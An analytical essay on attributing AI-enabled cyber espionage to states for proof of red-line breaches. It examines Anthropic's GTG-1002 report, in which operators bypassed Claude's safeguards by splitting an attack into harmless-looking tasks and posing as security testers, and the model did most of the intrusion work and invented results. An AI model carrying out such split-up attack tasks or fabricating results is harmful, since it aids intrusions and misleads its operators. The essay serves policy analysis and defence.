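# Attributing AI-enabled cyber and influence operations to states as evidence of red-line breaches

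## Red lines, attribution and what proof of a breach requires

Attribution in cybersecurity means naming who is responsible for an operation and giving reasons. Security firms and intelligence agencies have long done this, mostly from what intruders leave on the machines they enter, such as network addresses, file signatures and signs of how they work. Companies that run AI models now do it too, and their account records are a new kind of evidence. When a hacker or propagandist works through a chatbot, these records include the prompts, outputs, sign-up details and connection data. Several companies publish threat reports on misuse they found and stopped, and some of these reports name a state.

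Scientists, campaigners and some governments want red lines for AI, meaning stated limits on what an AI system may do, or on what a state may do with one, that nobody should ever cross. Rival states are unlikely to accept such a limit unless each can check whether the other keeps it. Inspectors could look at chips, models and laboratories, but states guard all of these closely. The alternative is behavioral verification, which means judging compliance from what states and their AI systems do in the outside world. Attribution is the step that links an act to a government, which makes attribution reports relevant to arms control. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's summary of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, similarly describes red lines as setting the threshold and incident monitoring as supplying the evidence needed to enforce it.

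### The proposed red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing as part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five red lines, one of which is that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13*, 24 people signed the statement, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

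That wording leaves an investigator several questions to settle. "Able" sets the line at capability, so a system crosses it before any attack takes place. "Autonomously" doesn't specify how many human decisions an operation can include and still count as autonomous. Someone also has to estimate the damage in money.

The statement also has a clause on deception, which covers a system that consistently misleads its own designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines. The clause does not cover propaganda, such as a ministry filling a neighboring country's social media with posts from invented citizens.

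The signatories' enforcement proposals focused mainly on developers. Governments would register large models and training runs, companies would have to show in advance that their systems would not cross the red lines, and access to world markets would depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The signatories did not explain how one state would show that another had crossed a line.

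The better-known *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, came eighteen months later. Launched during the UN General Assembly, it urged governments to reach an international agreement, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organizers endorse no particular red line but offer examples. For cyber operations, the example is a ban on the uncontrolled release of AI agents (models that use tools to carry out many-step tasks with little human direction) that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The ban would cover at least mass credential theft that novices could carry out, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended infrastructure, and finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. For influence operations (covert or deceptive attempts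 to shape public opinion), the example is a ban on deploying systems that are demonstrably more persuasive than human experts and are used to manipulate large populations.

By late November 2026 governments had not agreed on international red lines for AI, despite several appeals. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for such red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Australia, called for mandatory testing and for a possible UN institution that could set standards and enable verification. Their call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The next day President Trump told the General Assembly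 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework, which he wanted within a year (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). The summit in Barbados where he spoke produced a political appeal but no agreement, and Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

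The United States and China, the two governments whose agreement would matter most, have settled something narrower. After a summit in late September 2026, they agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, divides such incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, and any attribution has to tell the two apart. In November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he reported no limit on cyber operations, and cyberattacks with Chinese models came up only as a reason for American companies to stay ahead.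 jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. There is therefore no agreed AI red line yet for cyber or influence operations, and the cases have to be read as tests of a method for attribution.

Liu Chong, of a think tank tied to China's Ministry of State Security, prefers graded levels of risk to an abstract red line. The ministry is a foreign intelligence service that Western governments have repeatedly accused of sponsoring hackers, so the preference may be self-interested, but the idea has some merit. With a single line, a state accused of crossing it has every reason to dispute that it did, and a state that stops just short has done nothing wrong. Grades would let governments respond mildly to a mild breach on middling evidence. However, governments would then have to argue over which grade an incident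 belongs to, as well as who did it. Grades would also do little to satisfy someone who doubts that states can prove responsibility at all.

### What a system can do and what a state does with it

The organizers of the *Global Call* separate red lines on AI behaviors (what systems can do) from red lines on AI uses (what people and organizations may do with them). The type of red line determines what evidence counts as proof of a breach and who is responsible for it.

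Some red lines, such as the Beijing clause on cyberattacks, limit what an AI system is able to do. Evaluators can test for that ability in a laboratory. A real attack also proves it, and for this purpose the attacker's identity hardly matters. Suppose that spies from one country misuse a model built in another, and the model completes a ruinous attack on its own. The spies' government has done something hostile, but attributing the attack to it would not show who breached the red line. Under the clause's wording, the system that should not exist belongs to the company that built it, so the breach lies with that company, and perhaps with the state that was supposed to regulate it.

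To prove a breach of a limit on use, rather than on capability, an accuser has to show what a particular government did. One such limit is the 2024 undertaking by the United States and China that humans, and never AI, decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It does not restrict how capable any model may be. The London participants saw how hard a breach can be to prove where the rule requires human control, because an outsider can barely tell a human who decides from one who rubber-stamps what the machine proposes.

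Some published examples do not fit neatly into one category. The *Global Call* lists its cyber example under behaviors, yet it would prohibit a release, which is an act by the developer. It would not cover an intelligence service that builds an attack agent, keeps it in-house and runs it under supervision, because the service has not released the agent. The persuasion example requires both kinds of proof, a measurement showing that the system out-persuades experts and evidence that somebody used it on a population. An operation that uses an ordinary chatbot to translate posts and write comments would fall outside it, however hostile the government behind it. Even where a system is persuasive enough, its effect is hard to prove. Participants in London could not settle what "material" manipulation is or how to show that an AI system caused a given psychological harm, since people react differently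 and often late. The Future Society records that several of them also feared that requiring quantifiable evidence would mean nobody ever acts.

Espionage is a difficult case because it makes up much of what states do on each other's networks, and no treaty forbids it in general. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, concludes that cyber espionage in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, though the way a state carries it out may. The AI red lines leave roughly the same gap. Copying files leaves the originals in place and the victim's systems running, so it does not disrupt infrastructure. Whether it causes "serious financial losses" depends on what the spies took and who estimates the losses; stolen industrial designs might qualify, but a ministry's correspondence probably would not. If people chose the targets and approved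 the main steps, the operation may not have been autonomous either. The espionage campaign that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported in November 2025 could therefore be hard to place under any of these bans, even if the company's account is entirely accurate.

### Technical, legal and political attribution

People use the word "attribution" for three different findings, and much confusion about the cases comes from sliding between them.

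Technical attribution links an operation to machines and then to people. Analysts compare the traces of an intrusion with those of earlier ones, examine the operators' working hours and language, follow payments and, in the AI cases, read the account records. They usually state their certainty as low, moderate or high confidence, but nobody has measured how often "high confidence" attributions turn out wrong. The constant risk at this stage is a false flag, an operation made to look like someone else's.

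Legal attribution is a judgment that a state is responsible for what the people behind an operation did. It requires evidence of their relationship with the government, which investigators seldom find on a hacked machine.

Political attribution is a government's decision to say publicly that another state is responsible for an operation. A government may have good evidence but keep quiet to protect a source or a trade negotiation. It may also accuse another state on evidence it keeps secret. A UN group of governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, but Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law does not oblige a state to publish the information behind an attribution.

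A company's threat report can contain the technical finding but can't go much further on its own authority. The terms "state-sponsored" and "state-linked" obscure this limit, and neither is a legal term. Calling a group "state-sponsored" means judging that a state directs, pays or runs it. Calling it "state-linked" means only that it has some connection with a state's interests or personnel, not that the state gave an order.

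### When a state answers for hackers

Legal analysis usually starts with the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as customary law. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Four of the articles matter most in cyber cases.

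Article 4 covers organs of the state. If a military unit or intelligence service carries out an operation, the operation is the state's own act, whatever the rank of the officers involved. Article 5 extends this to other bodies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that capacity. A private company required by statute to intercept communications might qualify, but merely selling software to a ministry would not be enough.

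Most disputes about hackers fall under Article 8, which makes a state responsible for conduct that private persons in fact carry out on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, a state becomes responsible for conduct that was private when it happened if it later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own, though merely praising it is probably not enough.

None of the articles mentions software. The natural reading is that an AI agent is an instrument, and that its acts count legally as the acts of the people who run it. This reading is harder to apply when an agent does something its operators never asked for.

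International courts have disagreed about how much control Article 8 requires. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contra rebels' violations of the laws of war, even though it had financed, trained and equipped them and helped them choose targets. Responsibility would have required effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found this test too strict for organized armed groups. It required only overall control, meaning that the state must help plan or coordinate the group's military activity as well as pay and equip it, but need not have ordered the particular act. For individuals and loose groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the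 International Court of Justice kept the effective control test for questions of state responsibility.

The choice between the tests can decide whether a state is held responsible for hackers' actions. An intelligence service might, over many years, pay a contractor's wages, supply its tools and set its broad priorities. Under the overall control test, the contractor's intrusions are arguably the state's, provided the firm counts as an organized group. Under the effective control test, the accuser needs evidence of the state's control over the specific intrusion, and that evidence is held in a government office or in somebody's private messages. Tracing the intrusion to the state's territory isn't enough. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice refused to infer that a state must have known of an unlawful act merely because it controlled the territory where the act occurred.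 The court did allow the victim of such an act to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

### The five-link chain

Put the red lines and the law together and an accusation of breach comes apart into five claims, each of which has to hold:

1. The act happened.
2. An AI system did the part that the red line forbids.
3. These people ran it.
4. They acted for the state.
5. The act falls under the agreed ban.

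Different parties hold the evidence for each claim. The victim knows best whether the act happened. The AI company's account records help establish what the model did, if the operators used a company's service rather than running a model on their own machines. Technical attribution identifies the people responsible. Linking them to a state usually depends on intelligence that its owners don't want to reveal, and whether the act was a breach depends on how the agreement is interpreted.

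An accusation of a breach is less certain than any one of the five claims it depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 90 percent sure that the act happened, and 90 percent sure of each further claim, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probability that all five are true is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. To be 90 percent sure of the breach, the analyst would need to be nearly 98 percent sure at every step. No company or agency publishes such figures, and confidence levels don't convert into them. But even when a report has "high confidence" in who ran an operation, the probability of a breach can be only a little above 50 percent.

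An invented case shows what happens when a link is missing altogether. Two rival countries, Arland and Besk, have agreed that neither will use an AI agent to attack the other's hospitals. One night the records system of a hospital group in Besk goes down for two days. The hospital's logs prove that this was an attack. An AI company finds the account behind it, and the records show that the agent picked the machines and carried out the attack after a single instruction from a human. Payments and working hours link the account to four employees of a security firm in Arland's capital. The ban clearly covers an attack on a hospital.

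Besk's government now says that Arland has broken the agreement, and points out that the firm works for Arland's intelligence service. The firm's contract with the service is to test the defenses of Arland's own ministries. Nobody has found an order to attack the hospital or any sign that the service knew of the attack, and the hospital has received a ransom demand. The four men are not an organ of the state, no law gives their firm governmental powers, and a contract for other work is not an instruction to attack a hospital. Arland has also disowned the attack, calling the men criminals and offering to put them on trial. Besk has good evidence for four of the five links but cannot show that Arland breached the agreement.

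Besk has not cleared Arland either. A spoken order would leave the same record, and the ransom note might be a false flag. If the ban had also required each state to stop such attacks from its territory, Besk would have had to show only that Arland knew, or should have known, about the attack and did nothing.

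## The automated espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. The company calls the group GTG-1002, a label for a cluster of activity that doesn't identify anyone. Anthropic could observe the AI's part directly through its account records, but it had to infer almost everything about the people involved. It likewise published a lot of evidence about the automation and very little about the link to China.

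### From detection to disclosure

In mid-September 2025 one of Anthropic's automated misuse detectors flagged suspicious activity, and staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. They counted about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

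Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November, about two months after the first alert. In December, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, added details under oath at a House hearing. He said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. The House Committee on Homeland Security published the hearing record as *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

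The operators had built a control program around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A person entered a target, and the program split the attack into small technical jobs and passed them to many copies of the model, which used ordinary security-testing software. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also claimed to work for a cybersecurity firm that was testing defenses. They spread the jobs over many accounts and disguised where their connections came from.

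The model surveyed the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and, once a person approved, used them to get in. It then collected passwords, searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and wrote notes that another operator could use to continue the work. Anthropic found signs that the group later handed its access to other teams.

### How Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent

Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of the attack. It bases this estimate on the operation's speed, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity. At the peak, the accounts sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than a human could type. They also fed the model far more data than it wrote back as text. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was analyzing stolen files itself, because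 it would have written more if it had been explaining things to a human reader.

The speed is good evidence that software was issuing the requests. It is weaker evidence for the percentage, because Anthropic has published no calculation that leads from one to the other. The unit also changes. In the full report the figure refers to tactical work, while in a shorter web summary under the same title Anthropic applies it to "the campaign" as a whole. Graham spoke to Congress of campaign tasks, and also of work that had previously required humans. Counting tasks would give a different answer from counting hours. (The web summary originally put the peak at thousands of requests per second, an error that the company corrected the next day.)

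Two worked examples in the full report allow a rough check of Anthropic's figure. In one, the model spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, the model takes two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and the operator takes five to twenty minutes. Pairing the longest human time with the shortest machine time puts the human share of the total at 14 percent in both cases (10 of 70 minutes, 20 of 140). The opposite pairing puts it at about 1 percent. Measured by time, Anthropic's figure seems, if anything, to understate the model's share.

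But time is a poor measure of who did the difficult part. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part, and that humans did it. Anthropic also concedes that it can see only how people use Claude. It couldn't count any work the operators did by hand or with other software, so the total it used to calculate its percentage is partly a guess. Klein's other measure may be easier to interpret. He thought the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham gave Congress the same number as a preliminary estimate, with one human operator managing the model's work.

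### What people decided, and what the model got wrong

People chose the targets and decided when to move from surveying a system to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that they made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The experts in London worried that human review could become a rubber stamp, and a few minutes' review of several hours' work could be one. But these operators had a strong reason to look closely, because the model's results were often wrong. They included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries. Operators had to check every result, which slowed them down, and Anthropic regards such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

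The errors also complicate the investigation, because a message in an account record reporting that the model has broken into a ministry's database may be false. Anthropic says it validated the handful of successful intrusions but does not explain how. The victims' logs would be the natural way to check, but Anthropic has not named any victims.

### The evidence for Chinese sponsorship

Anthropic describes the attack phase by phase in its full report but gives no reasons for calling the group Chinese or state-sponsored. The New York Times noted the omission immediately in an article that The Star republished as *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025).

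Anthropic later outlined its reasons for the attribution. Klein told CyberScoop that the infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that the targets fitted the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was further evidence he could not disclose. In December, Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security much the same reasons. He added that the operators took lunch breaks, and he cited technical evidence from the network they had used to hide.

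The working hours are the weakest of these clues. Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines keep the same clock time as Beijing, private contractors also work office hours, and anyone planning a false flag could copy that schedule. Neither Klein nor Graham named the holiday, and it's hard to identify. China's National Day break starts on 1 October, probably after Anthropic had finished banning the accounts, so the pause may have come at an earlier stage of the operators' activity or during a lesser festival. The choice of targets is more informative, but outsiders can't judge it without knowing who the targets were.

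Overlapping infrastructure is the strongest evidence because it could tie the operators to a group that other investigators already know. However, groups with different employers may use the same supplier, and Anthropic has not said which earlier groups it means. In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) was more specific about a different operation, describing its attribution as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that others had already identified.

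Anthropic also stresses that GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, which analysts have long treated as reasons to suspect a state. Yet Anthropic argues in the same report that AI let the group reach a scale typical of state campaigns with little human involvement, and that less experienced groups may now be able to do the same. If Anthropic is right, the scale of an attack is now much weaker evidence of who is behind it.

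### One judgment in several wordings

In the full report as published on 13 November, Anthropic states without qualification that the operation was "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group". In the web summary, the company assesses "with high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, and that wording was still in place in late August 2026. The full report's wording presents an inference as an observation. Graham's written testimony keeps the confidence level but calls the group sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party in one passage and "affiliated with" it in another. Affiliation is a weaker claim than sponsorship, and a lawyer would also want to know which organ of the party or the state he meant.

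Others have been more cautious. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalog of hacking techniques, attributes the campaign to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". This phrase leaves open whether the actor was connected to China and, if so, how. MITRE's technical description closely follows Anthropic's, so MITRE probably chose the softer wording because it could not check Anthropic's finding, not because it had contrary evidence. The AI Incident Database, a public registry of harm involving AI, refers to "a purported Chinese state-linked group" in its entry *GTG-1002*.

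Some who repeated the story have also made stronger claims than Anthropic did. According to the entry *GTG-1002* in Malpedia, a German catalog of malware and hacking groups, the campaign lasted 18 months and focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report, and the duration is hard to reconcile with detection within two weeks. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that the Chinese government had just launched the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Anthropic had not claimed that the government itself ran the operation, and Graham described the targets in his written testimony as foreign governments and global companies. Many sources blame China, but most of them rely on the same unpublished judgment.

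### Whether any government has confirmed it

Independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution when the report came out, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. It isn't clear that any government has publicly confirmed it since.

The closest thing to official endorsement came from Congress. In a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) repeated that the group was state-sponsored. Its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article published the same day, so the letter adds no evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which announced the invitation, describes the automation more carefully. Its full heading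 calls the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous". Because a congressional committee does not conduct foreign policy, its letter is not a political attribution by the United States.

American officials' silence doesn't show that they doubt the finding, and Anthropic says it shared information about the threat with them. But a third country must decide whether to believe an accusation that no state has publicly endorsed.

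China has denied the accusation. On 14 November Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that he wasn't familiar with the report, objected to "accusations made without evidence" and said that China opposed hacking. Liu Pengyu of the Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation". Beijing regularly rejects such accusations, so a denial was likely whether or not this one was true. But Lin had a point about the evidence, because the full report, as it stood that day, contained none for its claim about China.

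### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Security researchers complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the addresses of attacking computers. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that other organizations use these indicators to check whether the same intruders have attacked them. Murray contrasts the report with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published detailed indicators. The Stack, a technology news site, makes the same comparison with the security firm Volexity, which released indicators a month before Anthropic's report, along with its own finding that a China-linked group was using AI. BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks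 met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to make them public. The Debrief, an online magazine, suggested that publishing detailed logs and victims' names could help imitators and complicate police work. These are reasonable grounds for withholding the details. Private sharing also gives the recipients a chance to notice mistakes, but it doesn't help governments that are left out, presumably including China.

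Publishing the indicators would have helped others compare GTG-1002 with known groups, which is relevant to the claim about China. But it would not have shown how much of the work the AI did, so it would have settled less than some critics implied. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, asked for evidence of the AI's role: prompts, code samples, failures and the number of times people had to intervene. That material is harder to release because prompts that got past the model's safeguards would help other attackers.

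Some critics questioned the company's motives. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models, which anyone can download and run. The story does advertise the power of Anthropic's model, and Graham used the case before Congress to argue for keeping advanced chips from China, a policy the company supports. But Anthropic also had to admit that its safeguards had failed and that its model had invented results. Meta, for its part, had a stake in open models. These interests make the attribution easy for Beijing to dismiss, though they don't show that it is wrong.

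Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why models that frustrate everyone else would be so obedient to attackers. His argument rests on experience with the tools of 2025. The account records would be stronger evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic can read them. Ars Technica also questioned the value of the automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. The low success rate limits the harm, but it doesn't contradict Anthropic's percentage, since an attack can run autonomously and still fail. There is little dispute that humans made some of the decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations, which thinks the attack marks a new era, also says that it was not entirely autonomous, and Klein himself said it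 was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers, who have access to private models, would run an espionage campaign through an American company that could detect them. Saade's answer was that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. Graham's was that the American model was the best available. The operators may also have been contractors using whatever worked, or Anthropic may be mistaken about who they were. The published evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

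### The case as proof of a breach

The first of the five links that an accusation of breach needs, that the act happened, is fairly well supported. Anthropic had the account records, warned the affected organizations and repeated its findings under oath. Most critics disputed the campaign's importance more than its existence. Confirmation from a victim would still help, particularly because the model's reports tended to include successes that had not happened.

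The AI's role is the best-documented part of the case, but it probably falls short of the proposed red lines. The attacks had human approval, so they were not the fully autonomous kind in the *Global Call*'s example. The Beijing statement's red line depends on what a system is able to do, and because the framework had fixed stops for approval, it is unclear whether the model could have continued unaided. Evaluators could find out by removing the approval steps in a laboratory. They would also need an estimate of the financial damage, which Anthropic has not published.

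The public has only a label for the operators and a timetable of their activity. Anthropic has named no person, company or military unit. The evidence linking the operators to the state is weaker still. A target list that suits the Ministry of State Security could equally come from its employees or from a contractor hoping to sell it the results. Anthropic has disclosed nothing about orders or payment. Its "high confidence" may rest on much better private evidence, but a rival state cannot be asked to accept that on trust. China had also not agreed to any ban covering espionage of this kind.

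### Whose breach it would be

Even if Anthropic's account is entirely correct, including the state sponsorship, and an agreed red line covered the campaign, the blame could still fall on China, Anthropic or the United States.

Under a limit on use, the responsible state would be China, because people working for it chose the targets and gave the instructions. So far, the only rule that Anthropic has accused them of breaking by using Claude is its own usage policy. Violating a private company's condition of service breaches no obligation between governments. In the same month as the attack, Anthropic tightened its terms to make access harder from places where it already refused to sell. States could create an obligation by agreeing that neither their agencies nor contractors under their control will use foreign models for attacks. An accuser would then need evidence that such an agency or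 contractor carried out the attack, and that evidence is missing here.

If the red line limits capability, responsibility for a breach would fall on Anthropic, which built the model and sold access to it. The company could argue that the operators deceived it and that it never lost control, since it ran Claude on its own service and could close the accounts. The *Global Call*'s example would forbid an "uncontrolled release", so someone would have to decide whether Anthropic was in control while the attacks went undetected for two weeks. Magaziner pressed Graham on this at the hearing. He thought that a request to find weaknesses in a network should be flagged immediately. But defenders make the same request every day, and Graham called the problem one of the key issues in cybersecurity.

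The United States is the least obvious state to accuse of a breach, but the case against it would require the least amount of secret evidence. There's no sign that the government directed Anthropic's conduct, so the release of Claude would not count as an act of the American state. The United States would be in breach only if it had promised to regulate its developers and had failed to do so. Graham described the government's testing of Claude before release as voluntary, which would fall well short of what the Beijing signatories proposed. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Fox Business that the United States was empowering its adversaries by racing to deploy such systems.

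China could make this argument without admitting anything about the hackers. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the operators had misused "an American model running on American infrastructure", which he meant as a reason to preserve the American lead. A Chinese diplomat could quote the same words to show that the forbidden system was American, and cite Anthropic's report as the main evidence.

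An agreement that worked this way would give companies a reason to keep quiet about misuse, because their reports, which supply most of the evidence, could put their own government in breach. But if only the user's state were blamed, developers' governments would have little reason to insist on safeguards. One solution is to give each state two duties, to answer for operations that it directs and to make its developers watch for misuse and report it. If a company detected an attack and reported it promptly, that would be evidence that its government had complied with the second duty. Proof of who sent the hackers would matter only to the first duty, and the monitoring could be checked from the developer's own records.

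The division helps only when the operators use a model whose owner monitors its use and is willing to report it. Graham said that Anthropic had caught this group because the group had to use American systems. He warned that if Chinese models became as good, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." If GTG-1002 had run a Chinese model on its own machines, the user and the developer would have come under the same government, and it would have been much easier to say whose breach it was. But investigators would have had no American account records, and would have had to work out from the victims' machines that an AI was involved.

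## Matching AI accounts to known hacking groups: Google's and Anthropic's 2026 reports

Anthropic said that GTG-1002 overlapped with earlier Chinese groups but never named them. In other cases, an AI company has matched an account to a particular group that security firms and governments already track. The company then doesn't need to prove that the group works for a state, because others have already made that case, sometimes years earlier. Matching is much faster than building an attribution from scratch, but any mistake in the older attribution carries over into the new one.

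### How a match works

An investigation can start when the company's detector flags an account or when an outside security firm passes on traces of a group it is watching. The investigators look for other accounts that share connection details, files or habits, and treat them all as one cluster. They then search the prompts and uploaded files for anything that exists outside the AI service, such as the operator's servers and malware, or the people and ministries the operator is interested in. They also note which language the operator writes in and at what hours.

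Analysts next compare the cluster with known hacking groups. A clue is strong evidence for a group if it often appears with that group and rarely with any other. A server that only one group has ever used is therefore stronger evidence than activity during Moscow office hours, which many groups could share.

An analyst can express the strength of a clue as a ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 percent of a group's accounts show a certain habit and only 10 percent of other hackers' accounts do, a ratio of eight. If the analyst had put the chance of a match at 10 percent, or odds of one to nine, finding the habit multiplies those odds by eight, to eight to nine, which is a probability of about 47 percent. AI companies don't publish calculations like this, but an informal judgment should follow the same logic.

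Finally, the investigators look for signs of the operation outside the AI company's own service. If an account collects email addresses and a phishing campaign soon reaches exactly those addresses, the account and the campaign very probably have the same operator, though the match doesn't show who that is.

Matching can at most establish that an account belongs to a particular group. An accusation of breach needs five links, and a match helps with the third, who ran the operation. The fourth, that these people acted for a state, comes from the older attribution of the group. A group here is a label that analysts put on activity that looks like one team's work, not a list of members, and each firm draws the boundaries for itself. Microsoft's "Forest Blizzard" is roughly what other researchers call APT28 or Fancy Bear, but Microsoft claims only that the labels overlap.

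### The disclosure of February 2024

The method first became public in February 2024, when Microsoft and its partner OpenAI disclosed that five known groups had been using OpenAI's models. They had started with the groups and looked for their accounts. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that the company collected activity from infrastructure it already associated with these groups, then shared it with OpenAI, which could look for misuse on its own service. If Microsoft was right about the infrastructure, there was little doubt about which group was behind an account.

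The groups had used the models for fairly ordinary work. Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, asked about satellite communications and radar. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, looked for think tanks and experts on North Korea and drafted text that was probably meant for phishing emails. Iran's Crimson Sandstorm also wrote phishing emails, including one meant to lure prominent feminists to a website. Of the two Chinese groups, Charcoal Typhoon asked for help with scripts and translations, while Salmon Typhoon used the models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies and other hacking groups. Microsoft and OpenAI saw no particularly novel attack techniques.

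Microsoft described the groups' ties to governments in several ways. It linked Forest Blizzard to a numbered unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and assessed that Crimson Sandstorm was connected to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It called the two Chinese groups "state-affiliated" and described Emerald Sleet only as North Korean. Microsoft could not have reached these judgments from the chats alone, because engineering students also ask the kind of questions about radar that would interest a military intelligence service.

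Microsoft also promised to notify other AI providers when it saw a hacking group using their services, and to share data so that each provider could "independently verify" the finding. A provider can confirm that somebody used its model in the way Microsoft described, and can read what they asked, but Microsoft or a government holds the evidence about whether that user works for the GRU.

### Google's reports on Gemini

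Google is better placed than most AI companies to match accounts to hacking groups. It has the account records for its Gemini models, and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims, so it can sometimes see both how an attacker used Gemini and what happened in the break-in. Google's threat intelligence group publishes a continuing series of reports on AI misuse. The table lists the main groups in three of those reports, with Google's description of each group and how the group used Gemini.

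| Edition | Group | Google's description | Use of Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | TEMP.Zagros | Iranian state-sponsored | Help with custom malware |
| November 2025 | UNC1069 | North Korean | Research on cryptocurrency wallets; messages to deceive victims |
| November 2025 | Unnamed | China-nexus | Deceptive messages, infrastructure and tools for data theft |
| February 2026 | APT42 | Iranian government-backed | Finding contacts, inventing personas, translation, debugging malware |
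| February 2026 | UNC2970 | North Korean government-backed | Profiling defense companies and their jobs |
| February 2026 | APT31 | China-based | Analyzing weaknesses of particular American targets |
| February 2026 | UNC795 | China-based | Fixing code and research, several days a week |
| February 2026 | APT41 | China-based; activity "likely associated" with it | Understanding and adapting hacking tools |
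| February 2026 | Temp.HEX | China-based | Details on people in Pakistan and on separatist organizations |
| February 2026 | UNC6418 | Unattributed | Looking for email addresses and account credentials |
| May 2026 | UNC2814 | Among clusters associated with China and North Korea | Research on flaws in routers and file-transfer software |
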